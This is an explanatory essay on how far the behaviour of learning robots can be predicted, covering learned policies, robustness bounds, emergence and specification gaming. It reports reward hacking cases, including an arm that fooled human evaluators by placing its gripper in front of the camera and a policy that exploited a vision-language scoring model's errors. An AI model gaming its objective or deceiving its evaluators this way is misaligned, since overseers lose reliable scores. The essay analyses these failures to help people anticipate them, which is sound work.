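# How far the behaviour of learning robots can be predicted

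## What there is to predict in a robot that learns

A learning robot gets some or all of its behaviour from data or from trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such robots fold laundry, make espresso, walk over rough ground and find their way through buildings. Their makers choose the body, the data and the training method, and training then determines how the robot responds to each situation. Nobody writes these responses down, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to state before release what a robot may do, and for a court or investigator to decide afterwards whether someone should have expected what it did.

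How predictable a learning robot is depends largely on what is being predicted. An observer can be certain that a robot cannot climb the stairs and still have no idea which way it will go round the table.

The examples and calculations use an invented tidying robot, which picks things up off the floor of a home and puts them away. In round figures, it weighs 40 kg, moves on wheels at up to 1 m/s, and has one arm with a reach of 0.8 m.

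### Making a learned policy

Training produces a *learned policy*. This is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. A neural network multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple bend or cut-off, and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does the same. Kadam and Parsa (2026), who surveyed 89 works in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that most recent policies of the largest kind have three to seven billion weights. Training adjusts the weights to push the policy towards an *objective*, which is a score or a set of examples. Designers write or collect the objective in the hope that it agrees with what they want, but it is not the same thing as what they want.

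Robots usually learn to handle objects by imitation. Suppose the tidying robot has to put cups on a tray. An operator repeatedly steers the arm through the job by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands. A training program then feeds each recorded image into the network, compares the network's command with the operator's, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The amount of data varies widely. ACT, a 2023 system for delicate two-handed jobs on cheap arms, needed 50 demonstrations per task. π0 ("pi-zero"), a general-purpose model from 2024, was trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings.

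*Reinforcement learning* can work without demonstrations. Engineers write a scoring rule, such as a point for every toy in the box and a deduction for every collision. The policy starts out moving mostly at random, typically in a physics simulator, where thousands of simulated copies can practise at once without being damaged by falls. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely. When the score stops rising, engineers copy the weights into the real robot. No simulator reproduces friction, motor lag and the softness of a carpet exactly, so engineers often vary these properties at random during training, and the policy has to work across the whole range. Many walking robots learn to walk this way. Evolutionary robotics, an older related method, keeps a population of candidate controllers, discards the low scorers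 and makes slightly altered copies of the rest.

The difference matters for prediction because an imitation policy is trained on recordings that people can watch. Pure reinforcement learning provides only a score, and the robot may learn any movement that earns it.

A *vision-language-action model* is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Its makers start from a model that already connects pictures with words, thanks to training on web data, and continue the training on robot recordings. They hope that the web knowledge carries over, so that the tidying robot could put "the dinosaur" in the toy box although no operator ever demonstrated the job with a dinosaur. Kadam and Parsa write such a policy as

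π(A | o)

where o is the observation (the camera images, the instruction, and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles) and A is a *chunk*, a short series of movements that the policy issues together. The upright bar means "given". The expression stands for a probability: for one and the same observation, many different chunks may be possible, some likelier than others, and the robot carries out one of them.

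Designers also combine these methods. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, describes NaVILA, a system in which a vision-language-action model produces instructions in words and a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning carries them out. Predicting that robot's behaviour requires predicting both learned policies and how they interact.

### Running the policy in a loop

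The tidying robot's cameras take a picture, the policy computes a chunk of movements, and the motors carry them out, which moves the cup or the robot. The cameras then take the next picture, and the cycle repeats until the task is over. One such run from start to finish is a *rollout*.

π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute each chunk on a desktop graphics card, and Google's Gemini Robotics takes about 250 milliseconds from end to end. At its top speed, the tidying robot would roll 7 cm in the first case and 25 cm in the second, so it would always be acting on a picture taken from a place it had just left.

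The policy's commands also help determine which images come next, which makes prediction harder. If the gripper lands a centimetre to the left of where the operator would have put it, the next image differs a little from every image in the recordings. The next command is then likely to be a little worse, and the image after that even less like the recordings. Engineers call this compounding error. Issuing movements in chunks reduces it but does not eliminate it. In the real-robot tests of *RobustVLA* (2025), small disturbances such as calibration errors and motor delays led to large failures later. The standard policies did not recover once a single movement had strayed, because skilled operators seldom make mistakes and so the demonstrations seldom showed how to correct them.

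Performance also does not fall predictably as the disturbance grows. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) changed the robot's starting pose and added noise to its movements. The effect on two reference models varied markedly between settings, and performance dropped severely at some of them. Good results from one starting pose are therefore weak evidence of good results from another.

### Frozen policies and policies that go on learning

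Many makers freeze the policy at release, so the weights stop changing and every unit of the product runs the same ones. Tests before release are then run on the same policy that will operate in people's homes. If the robot keeps learning in use, those tests cover only an earlier version of its policy. A forecast must then also account for the learning process and the data each household will supply, and two robots that were identical at release may come to behave differently.

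A middle way, now practical on a large scale, is for robots to collect experience in the field and for the maker to use it to train a new version. One method, RECAP, trains on demonstrations, the robot's own rollouts and corrections by human experts. Kadam and Parsa report its use for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes; on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled the output per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For prediction, the result is a series of frozen policies, each of which needs its own tests. Even an update that halves the failure rate makes the old figures wrong, and it may also change behaviour that nobody was measuring.

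A frozen policy can also behave differently from one day to the next, even though its weights do not change. Most vision-language-action models respond only to the current moment, but some have a memory. MemER, for example, stores selected camera images from the past several minutes and uses them to choose what to do. With such a memory, the tidying robot could pass the same sock twice and pick it up only once. Knowing from a data sheet that a policy is frozen is therefore less informative than it seems, unless one also knows what else the robot stores.

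### Why a fixed program can be hard to predict

Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) write in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* that robot software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, yet most robots are unpredictable once they are out in the world. They attribute this partly to several programs running at once and sharing control of the robot, and partly to the sensor data. A camera measures the light that reaches it but does not identify what the light came from, so a person in a red shirt may appear as a blob of red pixels that an apple could equally well have produced. People expect the robot to tell the two apart because they could do so themselves, and are baffled when it fails.

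The robot's network also hardly ever receives the same inputs twice. If a cloud dims the light and a cup is two millimetres further along, the network receives a set of numbers it has never received before.

The premise of determinism has weakened since 2021. Many current policies produce their movements by diffusion, or a close relative called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a chunk. The tidying robot could therefore go left round a chair on one occasion and right on the next, even if it saw an identical picture both times. An engineer can restore determinism by storing and reusing the random numbers, but a person in the room cannot. Two pieces of software can also give slightly different outputs for the same network and input, because computers round off and may do the sums in a different order. *The 7th International Verification of Neural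 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between programs that prove properties of networks. The organisers had to choose one reference version, and even then did not penalise answers that missed by up to 0.0001. Differences of that size are usually harmless, but inside a loop they can change a close decision.

Smart and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty by comparing a thermostat with a deep neural network. A small turn of the thermostat's dial adds a little heat and a larger turn adds more, so three numbers are enough to model the system. A deep neural network has millions of numbers, and they write that "there is no way to predict the effects of a small change" unless we have seen that exact change before.

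This is sound as a warning, but it goes too far as a statement about neural networks. Anyone who has the network can run it on a new setting and get its answer, even if nobody has tried that setting before. Prediction becomes difficult when the input isn't known in advance, or when one wants to know something about a whole range of inputs.

For a range of inputs there are bounds. Mathematicians call a function f *Lipschitz continuous* if there is some number K such that, for any two inputs u and v,

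|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K · |u − v|

In words, the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, published the first general-purpose algorithm for finding such a K, and better ones have followed. The simplest approach is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference, then multiply these factors together. Suppose a three-layer network takes the dial setting in degrees and returns the heater's power in per cent, and each layer can stretch a difference at most fourfold. K is then at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so turning the dial by one degree cannot change the power by more than 64 percentage points, even if nobody has tried that change before.

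The product also offers little reassurance, because it assumes that every layer in turn stretches the signal in the worst possible direction, which hardly ever happens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) goes through a calculation by Scaman and Virmaux for very wide layers with unrelated weights, where the product is too large by a factor of about 3.14 for each join between layers. Three layers have two joins, which makes the product roughly 10 times too large, so the heater's true limit would be nearer 6 points than 64. With ten layers, the factor is about 30,000. The layers of a real network are related, so these figures only give an idea of the scale. Finding the exact K is NP-hard, which in practice means that the work can become infeasible as networks grow.

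Vision-language-action models are harder to analyse because they contain attention layers, which relate the parts of an input to one another. For these layers, Luo and colleagues find no K that holds for all inputs, only values that hold within a limited region. A limited region may be all that a robot needs, since camera pixels have a smallest and a largest value, but the bound grows with the size of the region and the length of the input. The analysis is harder still when the network is in a loop with a moving machine. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that the precise methods need too much computation for large networks, and the methods that need less computation give very cautious answers.

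Researchers can also measure how a policy responds to changes that should make no difference. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) changes only such details of a scene, for example the lighting or background clutter, and records how far the policy's chosen movement shifts. A large shift is a bad sign, and it can be detected before the robot tries the task. The measurement holds for the scenes tested but may not hold for others.

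The thermostat and the large network differ only in degree. An engineer can state a tight relation between the thermostat's dial and the heat, but for the network can offer only a loose relation or a spot check. The number of parameters, which Smart and colleagues give as the technical reason, is a rough guide at best. An ordinary on-off thermostat has hardly any parameters, yet at the switching point a tiny turn of the dial takes the boiler from off to full power. Their comparison of the developer's job to coaching is more convincing, since the developer supplies examples, watches the results, and supplies more.

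### Whose surprise

People often call the behaviour of learning robots "emergent", and the word can mean almost anything. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, tried to pin it down with a test, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Their field, artificial life, builds programs and robots that imitate living things, and they felt that colleagues were using the label to avoid explaining their results. The test has three conditions:

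- The designer has built the system by describing small, local interactions in one language, the design language.
- An observer who knows the design in full describes what the running system does as a whole, in another language, the observation language.
- The link between the two is not obvious to this observer, who is therefore surprised.

The test is how hard it is to get from a description of the rules to a description of the behaviour. A passing surprise is not enough, since people are easy to surprise. Langton's ant, a dot that moves about on a grid, passes. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left; on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. After thousands of moves it starts to build a straight, repeating "highway", and someone who knows both rules still does not see why. A robot that follows walls because it has one routine for seeking walls and another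 for avoiding obstacles fails, because anybody who knows about the two routines can work out that it will follow walls.

Behaviour is emergent, in the sense used here, if someone who knows a system's design still cannot readily derive the behaviour from it. A program from 1987 makes simulated birds fly in a flock using three simple steering rules. Ronald and colleagues consider that the flocking was emergent when the program was new, and that one could now say it no longer is, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar. Only the observers have changed, so whether behaviour is emergent depends on the observer as well as the system.

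That makes the test a poor way to measure robots, because two competent people may disagree and both be right. It is more useful as a reminder to ask who was surprised and what that person knew. A customer who has never read the manual does not count as an observer. With modern policies, there is some doubt about whether anyone does, because an engineer can have access to every one of several billion weights without being "fully aware" of the design in any useful sense.

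Two of the three, Ronald and Sipper (2001), later sorted surprises into grades in *Surprise versus unsurprise*: "unsurprise", "unsurprising surprise", which stays within known limits, and "surprising surprise", which leaves the observer "totally and utterly taken aback". They explain the first two with made-up stories. In the first, an engineer paints lines on an office floor for a mail cart to follow, and needs only geometry to foresee everything of interest. In the second, the same engineer uses an evolutionary method to produce a robot that collects rubbish from office floors at night. Tests show that it picks up 72% of the items, and the company's president is ready to pay for it. But the engineer cannot explain the robot's strange paths in terms of sensors, motors and control rules. If the president asks for a different office or a different way of sorting the rubbish, the engineer can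 only run the evolution again.

Unsurprising surprise is comfortable as long as the limits hold. *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, an earlier version of the argument by Ronald and Sipper, gives a fictional example, with invented figures, in which they do not. A neural network that recognises faces at the door of a city hall scores 98.5% in the laboratory and 2.3% on its first day at work. The engineer traces the failure to the lighting, but that is an explanation in the observation language, and the engineer cannot tell from the weights which change will cause the next failure. Real systems can fail in the same way. Engineers call a difference between the situations a policy met in training or testing and those it meets in use a *distribution shift*, and a success rate measured on one side of it may be worthless on the other.

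### Four levels of prediction

The engineer in the rubbish story could predict one thing about the robot but not another. Separating four levels helps to show which is which.

The *body* level concerns what is physically possible. On a flat floor, with nobody pushing it, the tidying robot can travel at most 10 m in ten seconds, and its arm reaches another 0.8 m. Whatever its policy does, it cannot reach a vase 12 m away in that time, and we can predict this without seeing its software.

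At the *outcome* level, we predict what the robot will tend to bring about, but not when it will act or what route it will take. If its training rewarded a clear floor, it will tend to clear the floor, and that may include removing a half-finished jigsaw puzzle from the carpet.

The *frequency* level covers how often a kind of event occurs, such as one cup in 200 being dropped. The *motion* level covers the robot's exact next movements, such as the gripper swinging 12 cm to the left and closing within the next half second.

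The mail cart is predictable in all four respects. The rubbish robot is predictable in frequency but not in motion. If 50 scraps lie on the floor every night, the robot, at its 72% success rate, leaves 14 of them on average. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, it leaves between 8 and 20 on about nineteen nights out of twenty. The president can plan the cleaners' hours from that range, but nobody can tell him which scraps will be left or what path the robot will take between the desks. If the attempts are not independent, for instance because the robot misses every transparent cup, the number of scraps left after an office party will fall well outside the range.

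A robot's movements can also be predictable when their outcome is not. An engineer with a copy of the policy, the current camera picture and the stored random numbers can compute the tidying robot's next chunk of movements exactly and still not know whether the cup will end up on the tray. Similarly, the physical limits of a newly trained, untested robot are easy to work out, but nobody knows its failure rate.

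Which level matters depends on the harm. Whether the tidying robot can fall down the stairs onto somebody depends mainly on its body and on where the stairs are. An owner worried about crockery needs to know how often the robot drops things, not the path of its arm. If a toddler is crawling beside the robot, a low average rate of collisions is not much help, and someone has to know where the arm will be in half a second.

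## Does a learning robot stay within the objectives its designers set?

People are often reassured that learning robots can only pursue the objectives their designers gave them. If this were true in the sense a customer would understand it, anyone could easily predict what a robot would bring about by reading its objective. People were already arguing about this claim before there were learning robots, when the best-known learning machine played draughts.

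### An old argument about machines

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished building. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later versions of the remark often add the word "only", which she did not use. She also did not assume that the person giving the orders would know the result in advance. For example, she suggested using the engine to settle calculations of the moon's motion, for which published figures agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients.

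In 1950 Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, largely because he did his own calculations hastily. But he also argued that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. He also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent.

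The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines can produce things people have not put into them. His main evidence was a draughts program at IBM, which could beat its programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He warned that such machines might work too fast for people to understand what was happening in time to step in. They might also pursue a badly stated purpose to the letter, so he wrote that people should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy, and a machine trained on war games could win on points while destroying the country it was supposed to defend.

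Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still called the later fears "largely unjustified" and objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

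Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests. Samuel had lost games to his own program, so he can hardly have believed he could foresee its moves. He was arguing about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener was arguing about whether anyone can predict it in time. The bottle factory example fits both accounts, because the factory does exactly what its programmer specified and ruins its owner by doing so.

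On forecasting, Wiener had the stronger argument. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" include anything that follows from the instructions, even unwelcome results reached through many steps, and those results are hard to work out in advance. One reason, given in a passage in Creative Computing (1977), is that a learning program's behaviour is "highly conditional on the task environment", so knowing the program does not mean the programmer can accurately predict what it will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias later drew conclusions from this about who is responsible, but the difficulty of forecasting does not depend on the answer.

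### Three meanings of "within the objectives"

When people say that a learning robot stays within its objectives, they may mean that training produced its behaviour. Hardware faults aside, this is true of every learned policy. The training program computed the tidying robot's weights from the data and the score, and those weights determine what it does. This would be equally true if the robot had learned to throw the toys out of the window. Samuel's claim is of this kind. It can't support a forecast, because it is consistent with anything a robot might learn to do.

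They may instead mean that the robot scores well on the written objective. This is often true because training keeps whatever raises the score, so a forecaster can work out which outcomes would score highly and expect one of them. But training can get stuck on a mediocre solution, and a policy that scored well in training can do badly in conditions that differ from those in training.

A customer will probably take the claim to mean that the robot does what its designers wanted. But a robot can get an excellent score on its written objective in a way the designers did not want, which is usually called *specification gaming*. "Reward hacking" means much the same when the objective is a reward.

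The evidence for specification gaming is mostly individual cases that researchers reported because they were striking. These cases prove that it happens and show what to look for, but nobody can estimate from them how often it happens, because researchers rarely report uneventful training runs.

### Early cases from simulators and laboratories

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements hardly ever produce one. So they added smaller rewards for partial progress, which engineers call *shaping*. At each time step the arm could receive 0.125 if its fingers were close to the brick, 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked. They chose 3 cm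 because they reasoned that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

While the designers were working on these rewards, the arm in one version learned to flip the brick over. The grasping reward was meant to teach the arm to hold the brick, but the program calculated it from the wrong reference point, on the brick's underside. Flipping the brick raised that point, so the arm could earn the reward without grasping anything.

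In another version the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. Under the published values, an arm that held the brick for all 150 steps of an attempt would collect at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 points in grasping reward, while policies that stacked reliably collected more than 100. The values may have been different when the fault appeared, but if they were similar, the arm was missing most of the available points. Training had settled on a small, steady reward because reaching the larger one meant briefly receiving less. Someone who predicted from the scoring rules that the arm would find the best way to earn points would have been wrong.

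In the best-known case, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human judgement instead of a written reward formula. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A program then works out a reward that would explain these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on that reward. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. The backflip was more elegant than the one the researchers got from a formula they had spent two hours writing.

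Researchers used people's choices between video clips to teach a robot to grasp objects. OpenAI reports that the robot instead learned to move its gripper into the camera's line of sight, which from that angle gave the false impression that it had hold of the object. This happened because the evaluators could reward only what looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

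A robot can also surprise its designers and still do what they wanted. Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage (*Robots that can adapt like animals*, 2014). *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how, before any damage occurred, they used an evolutionary search in a simulator to build up a large store of different gaits. The search looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team thought it was impossible to walk with all six feet on the ground 0% of the time, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

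Lehman and colleagues class the elbow-walker as a legitimate solution, which seems right, although people often list it alongside the flipped brick. The team wanted fast gaits that used the legs in unusual ways, and it got one. A minor qualification is that the program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run, in order to measure the settled gait, so the feet could touch the ground while the robot was turning over. The case shows that a team can read its own objective carefully, consider the exact condition in question, and still be wrong about what is possible.

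The same collection includes a failure of the opposite kind, in which behaviour that would have been deadly earned a perfect score. In 1997 a researcher used evolution to design the software that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The score rewarded a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Solutions with near-perfect scores turned up almost at once. They braked so hard that the value for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as a very gentle landing.

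### Scoring by models that watch the robot

Those cases are between nine and thirty years old, and robot makers now have less need to write formulas. They can use a vision-language model, which connects pictures with words, to judge from the robot's camera images whether an attempt succeeded. This matters more now that makers continue to train vision-language-action models by trial and error on many different jobs, because every attempt needs a score.

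The scoring model can be fooled much as the human evaluators were in 2017. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gave a scoring model the images so far, a description of the task and a general instruction to answer with a reward of one or zero. In one test, the robot had to assemble a nut. During training, the reward from the scoring model kept rising while the true success signal, which was hidden from the policy, stayed at zero. The scoring model often marked the task as successful before it was complete, and the policy learned to create the situations that led to this error. As a remedy, the paper uses demonstrations to improve the scoring model's instructions.

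A low error rate offers limited protection here. Suppose a scoring model recognises 99% of failures correctly, and a robot makes 10,000 early attempts at a difficult job, all of which fail. The model wrongly scores 100 of them as successes. Only those 100 attempts are rewarded, so training makes movements like them more common. Eventually, most attempts may be failures that the model scores as successes. The 99% figure would then no longer hold, because it was measured on a different mix of attempts.

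For that reason, researchers have begun to test scoring models by training a policy against them, not just by using a fixed set of videos. *CriticHack* (2026) is about evaluating visual rewards this way. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trains robots with a video-language model as their only source of reward. Its tests include resistance to reward hacking, with GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro for comparison. It also uses the method to teach new tasks to a vision-language-action model that already has a good deal of training.

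Engineers can also ask a language model to write the reward as a program. This saves work, but a well-written program can still measure the wrong point on the brick. Its advantage over a model that scores videos directly is that a person can read the program before training starts. A scoring model's standard of success is encoded in its weights, so people can learn about it only by showing the model examples.

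### What a penalty does

Designers who foresee a particular bad behaviour usually add a penalty for it, so that it costs points. A penalty makes the behaviour more expensive without forbidding it. Suppose the tidying robot earns 1 point for each toy it puts in the box and loses p points for each collision with the furniture. If it puts away n toys an hour and has c collisions, its hourly score is

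n − p × c

The table compares three ways of working, with invented figures.

| Way of working | Toys per hour | Collisions per hour | Score if a collision costs 4 | Score if a collision costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Brisk | 33 | 0.2 | 32.2 | 31 |
| Hasty | 45 | 3 | 33 | 15 |

At 4 points per collision, hasty work scores best. It loses 12 points to collisions but brings in 15 more toys than careful work. A designer who sees the dents in the furniture might raise the penalty to 10. Hasty work then scores far worse, but brisk work scores best, with 31 points, and a robot working that way still hits something about once every five hours. Careful work is the best of the three only if the penalty is above 15 points, and there may be a fourth way of working that the designer didn't consider.

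Raising the penalty much further causes a different problem. Early in training the robot is clumsy. If it manages two toys and one collision in an hour and the penalty is 50 points, it scores −48, whereas a robot that stands still scores 0. Training may then produce a robot that avoids collisions by never moving.

Penalties are weakest against harm that is rare and serious. Suppose a robot loses 1,000 points for knocking a person over, and a short cut through the hall leads to this once in 10,000 hours. The average penalty for using the short cut is 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 points an hour. If the short cut saves enough time for one extra toy an hour, worth 1 point, the robot gains ten times as many points as it loses. Designers who choose these numbers accept that trade-off, though few would if someone described it to them in words. If nobody is knocked over during training, the penalty never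 affects the score.

A *hard limit* acts outside the learned policy. The makers could add a separate program between the policy and the wheels that cuts the speed to 0.3 m/s whenever a sensor detects something within a metre. Even if the policy commands 1 m/s, the robot will then move at 0.3 m/s. The number of toys doesn't affect this limit, so a forecaster can rely on it without knowing anything about the score.

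Designers can rely on less than it may seem, because a learning robot can meet its objective in ways they did not expect. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open and close, and expected the arm to push the box about clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to sweep the gripper across the table and hit the box hard enough to force the fingers apart and wedge the box between them. The arm could then carry the box around. In another experiment, a fault had switched off the main motor of a simulated arm. The arm learned to turn its elbow slowly away from the target and whip it back, which swung the whole robot round bit by bit until it reached the target.

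In both experiments the limit held. The gripper's motor never opened the fingers, and the main motor never turned. But the researchers were wrong to infer that the fingers would stay shut and the arm would stay put. The tidying robot's speed limit has the same weakness. If its distance sensor faces forwards, the limit does not apply when the robot reverses towards somebody, and if reversing is quicker, training will favour it. A hard limit also covers only the quantity it restricts, so a robot moving at 0.3 m/s can still tidy away a half-finished jigsaw.

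### Policies that learn by imitation

A robot trained by imitation has no reward to exploit, so it is much less likely to use tricks like flipping the brick. A forecaster can also use the recordings to get a fair idea of what the robot will do in similar situations. This is a good reason to prefer imitation where predictability matters.

A policy can match the recordings closely and still fail at the job. Suppose the recording of one cup going onto the tray contains 500 commands, of which ten close the gripper. A policy that copies the other 490 perfectly but never closes the gripper matches 98% of the commands and moves no cups. This failure can happen without any search for a loophole, because the objective counts every command equally even though a few matter far more than the rest. How closely a policy matches the recordings is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot will succeed.

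The recordings also contain habits that nobody meant to teach. If the operators always let go of the cup 2 cm above the tray because the remote control was awkward, the robot will tend to do the same. The owner may object to the noise even though the robot has imitated the operators faithfully.

A harder problem is that the recordings usually fit more than one purpose. If the operators put away every small object they found, and all of those objects happened to be toys, the recordings cannot show whether the robot has learned to put away toys or small objects in general. The designers know which they meant, and may not notice the ambiguity until the robot encounters a small object that isn't a toy, such as a set of keys. With a written reward, someone can at least read the formula and see that it doesn't cover keys.

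Many makers first train a robot by imitation and then improve its policy by trial and error, as with the laundry and espresso robots trained with RECAP. The second stage reintroduces a reward, along with the problems rewards can cause. The longer this stage lasts, the less reliable a forecast based on the imitated recordings becomes.

### Robots that form their own goals

In the cases so far, the designers chose the objective, even if they chose it badly. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook consider robots that would choose their own goals. They think designers can't list in advance every goal a robot might need in a changing environment, though they do not argue that anyone should build robots that choose their own.

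Rolf and Crook distinguish sub-goals from entirely new goals. Ordinary planning software breaks a goal down into sub-goals. To fetch a toy, for example, a robot may need to go to the sofa, and to get there it may need to open a door. Rolf and Crook hold that such sub-goals "stay within existing design parameters", because the designers supplied the original goal. An entirely new goal would come from a *value function*, a formula or network that estimates how good any given situation would be. The robot would look for situations with a high value, including ones it had never experienced. For example, a household robot that had run out of instructions might predict that a cake would make its owner happy, and start baking one.

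Their examples show how this could go wrong. The cake may contain something a visitor is allergic to. A robot that has learned how much the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner may injure or kill the dog while trying to silence it. A robot sent to a bank machine for cash may fail to get any and take somebody else's, because at home it was always allowed to pick up whatever its owner asked for.

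The distinction between sub-goals and new goals is less sharp than Rolf and Crook make it. A sub-goal can be just as unwelcome as a new goal. If the toy is behind a sleeping dog, "move the dog" is a valid sub-goal of "fetch the toy", though the designers may never have thought of it. The robot that bakes a cake is still scoring well on a value function that somebody designed, so neither robot has escaped its objective. But a robot with a value function takes more work to predict than one with a fixed goal, because the forecaster must work out which situation will score highest in a particular home before asking how the robot might bring it about.

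Rolf and Crook's own proposal would add to that work. They want the robot to learn some of its values from the people around it, through motives such as empathy and the need for social acceptance, because no fixed set of rules could cover every case. This might well make the robot behave better, but its objective would also change after release and differ from one household to the next. They accept that such a robot might also pick up human failings.

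Robots can already get some new goals from their owners' instructions. Rolf and Crook also count a goal as new if it comes from an instruction that the designers did not foresee, and a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model accepts instructions in ordinary language. Its makers can't review these goals before release, because customers haven't given the instructions yet. They can only decide which kinds of instruction the robot should refuse, and test whether it does.

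### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Someone who knows a robot's objective usually still doesn't know which movements will achieve it. One form of this problem is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

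Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they could still expect it to win. As a chess program gets stronger, its makers can be more confident that it will win, even though its next move becomes harder for them to predict.

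A thought experiment shows that these are two separate kinds of knowledge. A spectator who knows little about chess sees that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and gives each a probability of 5%. If Deep Blue were replaced with a machine that picks its moves at random, the spectator's forecast for the next move would stay the same, but the forecast for the game should change from a win to a loss. Knowing that a player is trying to win and is good at it therefore adds information that a list of probabilities for the next move does not contain. It also helps the spectator interpret an odd move, which is probably a blunder if the random machine made it but a good move the spectator overlooked if Deep Blue did.

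A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. That is true in theory, for robots as well as chess programs, and the principle allows for this objection because it covers only prediction without a machine's help.

The pattern doesn't depend on great intelligence. Lehman and colleagues describe small real robots, with two wheels and two light sensors, that were evolved to drive towards a lamp. The textbook method is to steer towards the brighter side, but some of the robots backed into the light and others reached it by spinning in lopsided circles. The researchers would have correctly predicted where the robots ended up, but almost nothing about how they got there.

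In another experiment, robots competed for food and could signal with a blue light. The researchers expected them to keep their lights off so as not to help their rivals. Some robots avoided helping their rivals in a way the researchers had not expected. They lit up after finding the food but drove behind it, where the others could not see the light.

This kind of prediction requires a competent robot, and many robots aren't competent enough. If the tidying robot succeeds with 95% of objects and each attempt is independent, the chance that it clears a floor of ten objects is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. A prediction that it will clear the floor is then wrong on about two evenings in five. When such a robot moves oddly, its owner can't assume it has a good reason, such as avoiding a wet patch, because it may just have made a mistake.

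Predicting a robot's behaviour from its goal also requires identifying the right goal. Greater competence makes a robot easier to predict only if the forecaster knows what it has become competent at. Someone who thought that the robot in the 2017 experiment was learning to grasp would have predicted a grasp, and would have become more confident as its reward rose, even though more training would have made the forecast worse. The useful description of the goal was "look to the evaluator as if you are grasping", and nobody seems to have thought of that description until the robot behaved that way.

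Chess is also misleading because only winning matters in a game, and Deep Blue could affect nothing but the board. A home contains many things besides toys, and we could correctly predict that the floor will be clear by six o'clock without knowing what will happen to a jigsaw, a water bowl or a toddler in the meantime. The more ways a robot can move to achieve its goal, the less we can infer about side effects from the goal. To predict them, we need to look at how often they occur in tests, the hard limits on the robot, and what its body can do.

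### Reading an objective before training

Popov and colleagues found the faults by training the arm and watching what it did, and they advise that "great care must be taken when defining the reward function". A team can take some of that care before training, when changes are easy to make. The checks below, which follow from the cases above, will not catch everything, since a team can examine a condition and wrongly conclude that nothing could satisfy it.

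- Beside each part of the score, write down the event the designers want and the quantity the program actually measures. For the flipped brick, these would have been "the arm is holding the brick" and "this point on the brick is high enough".
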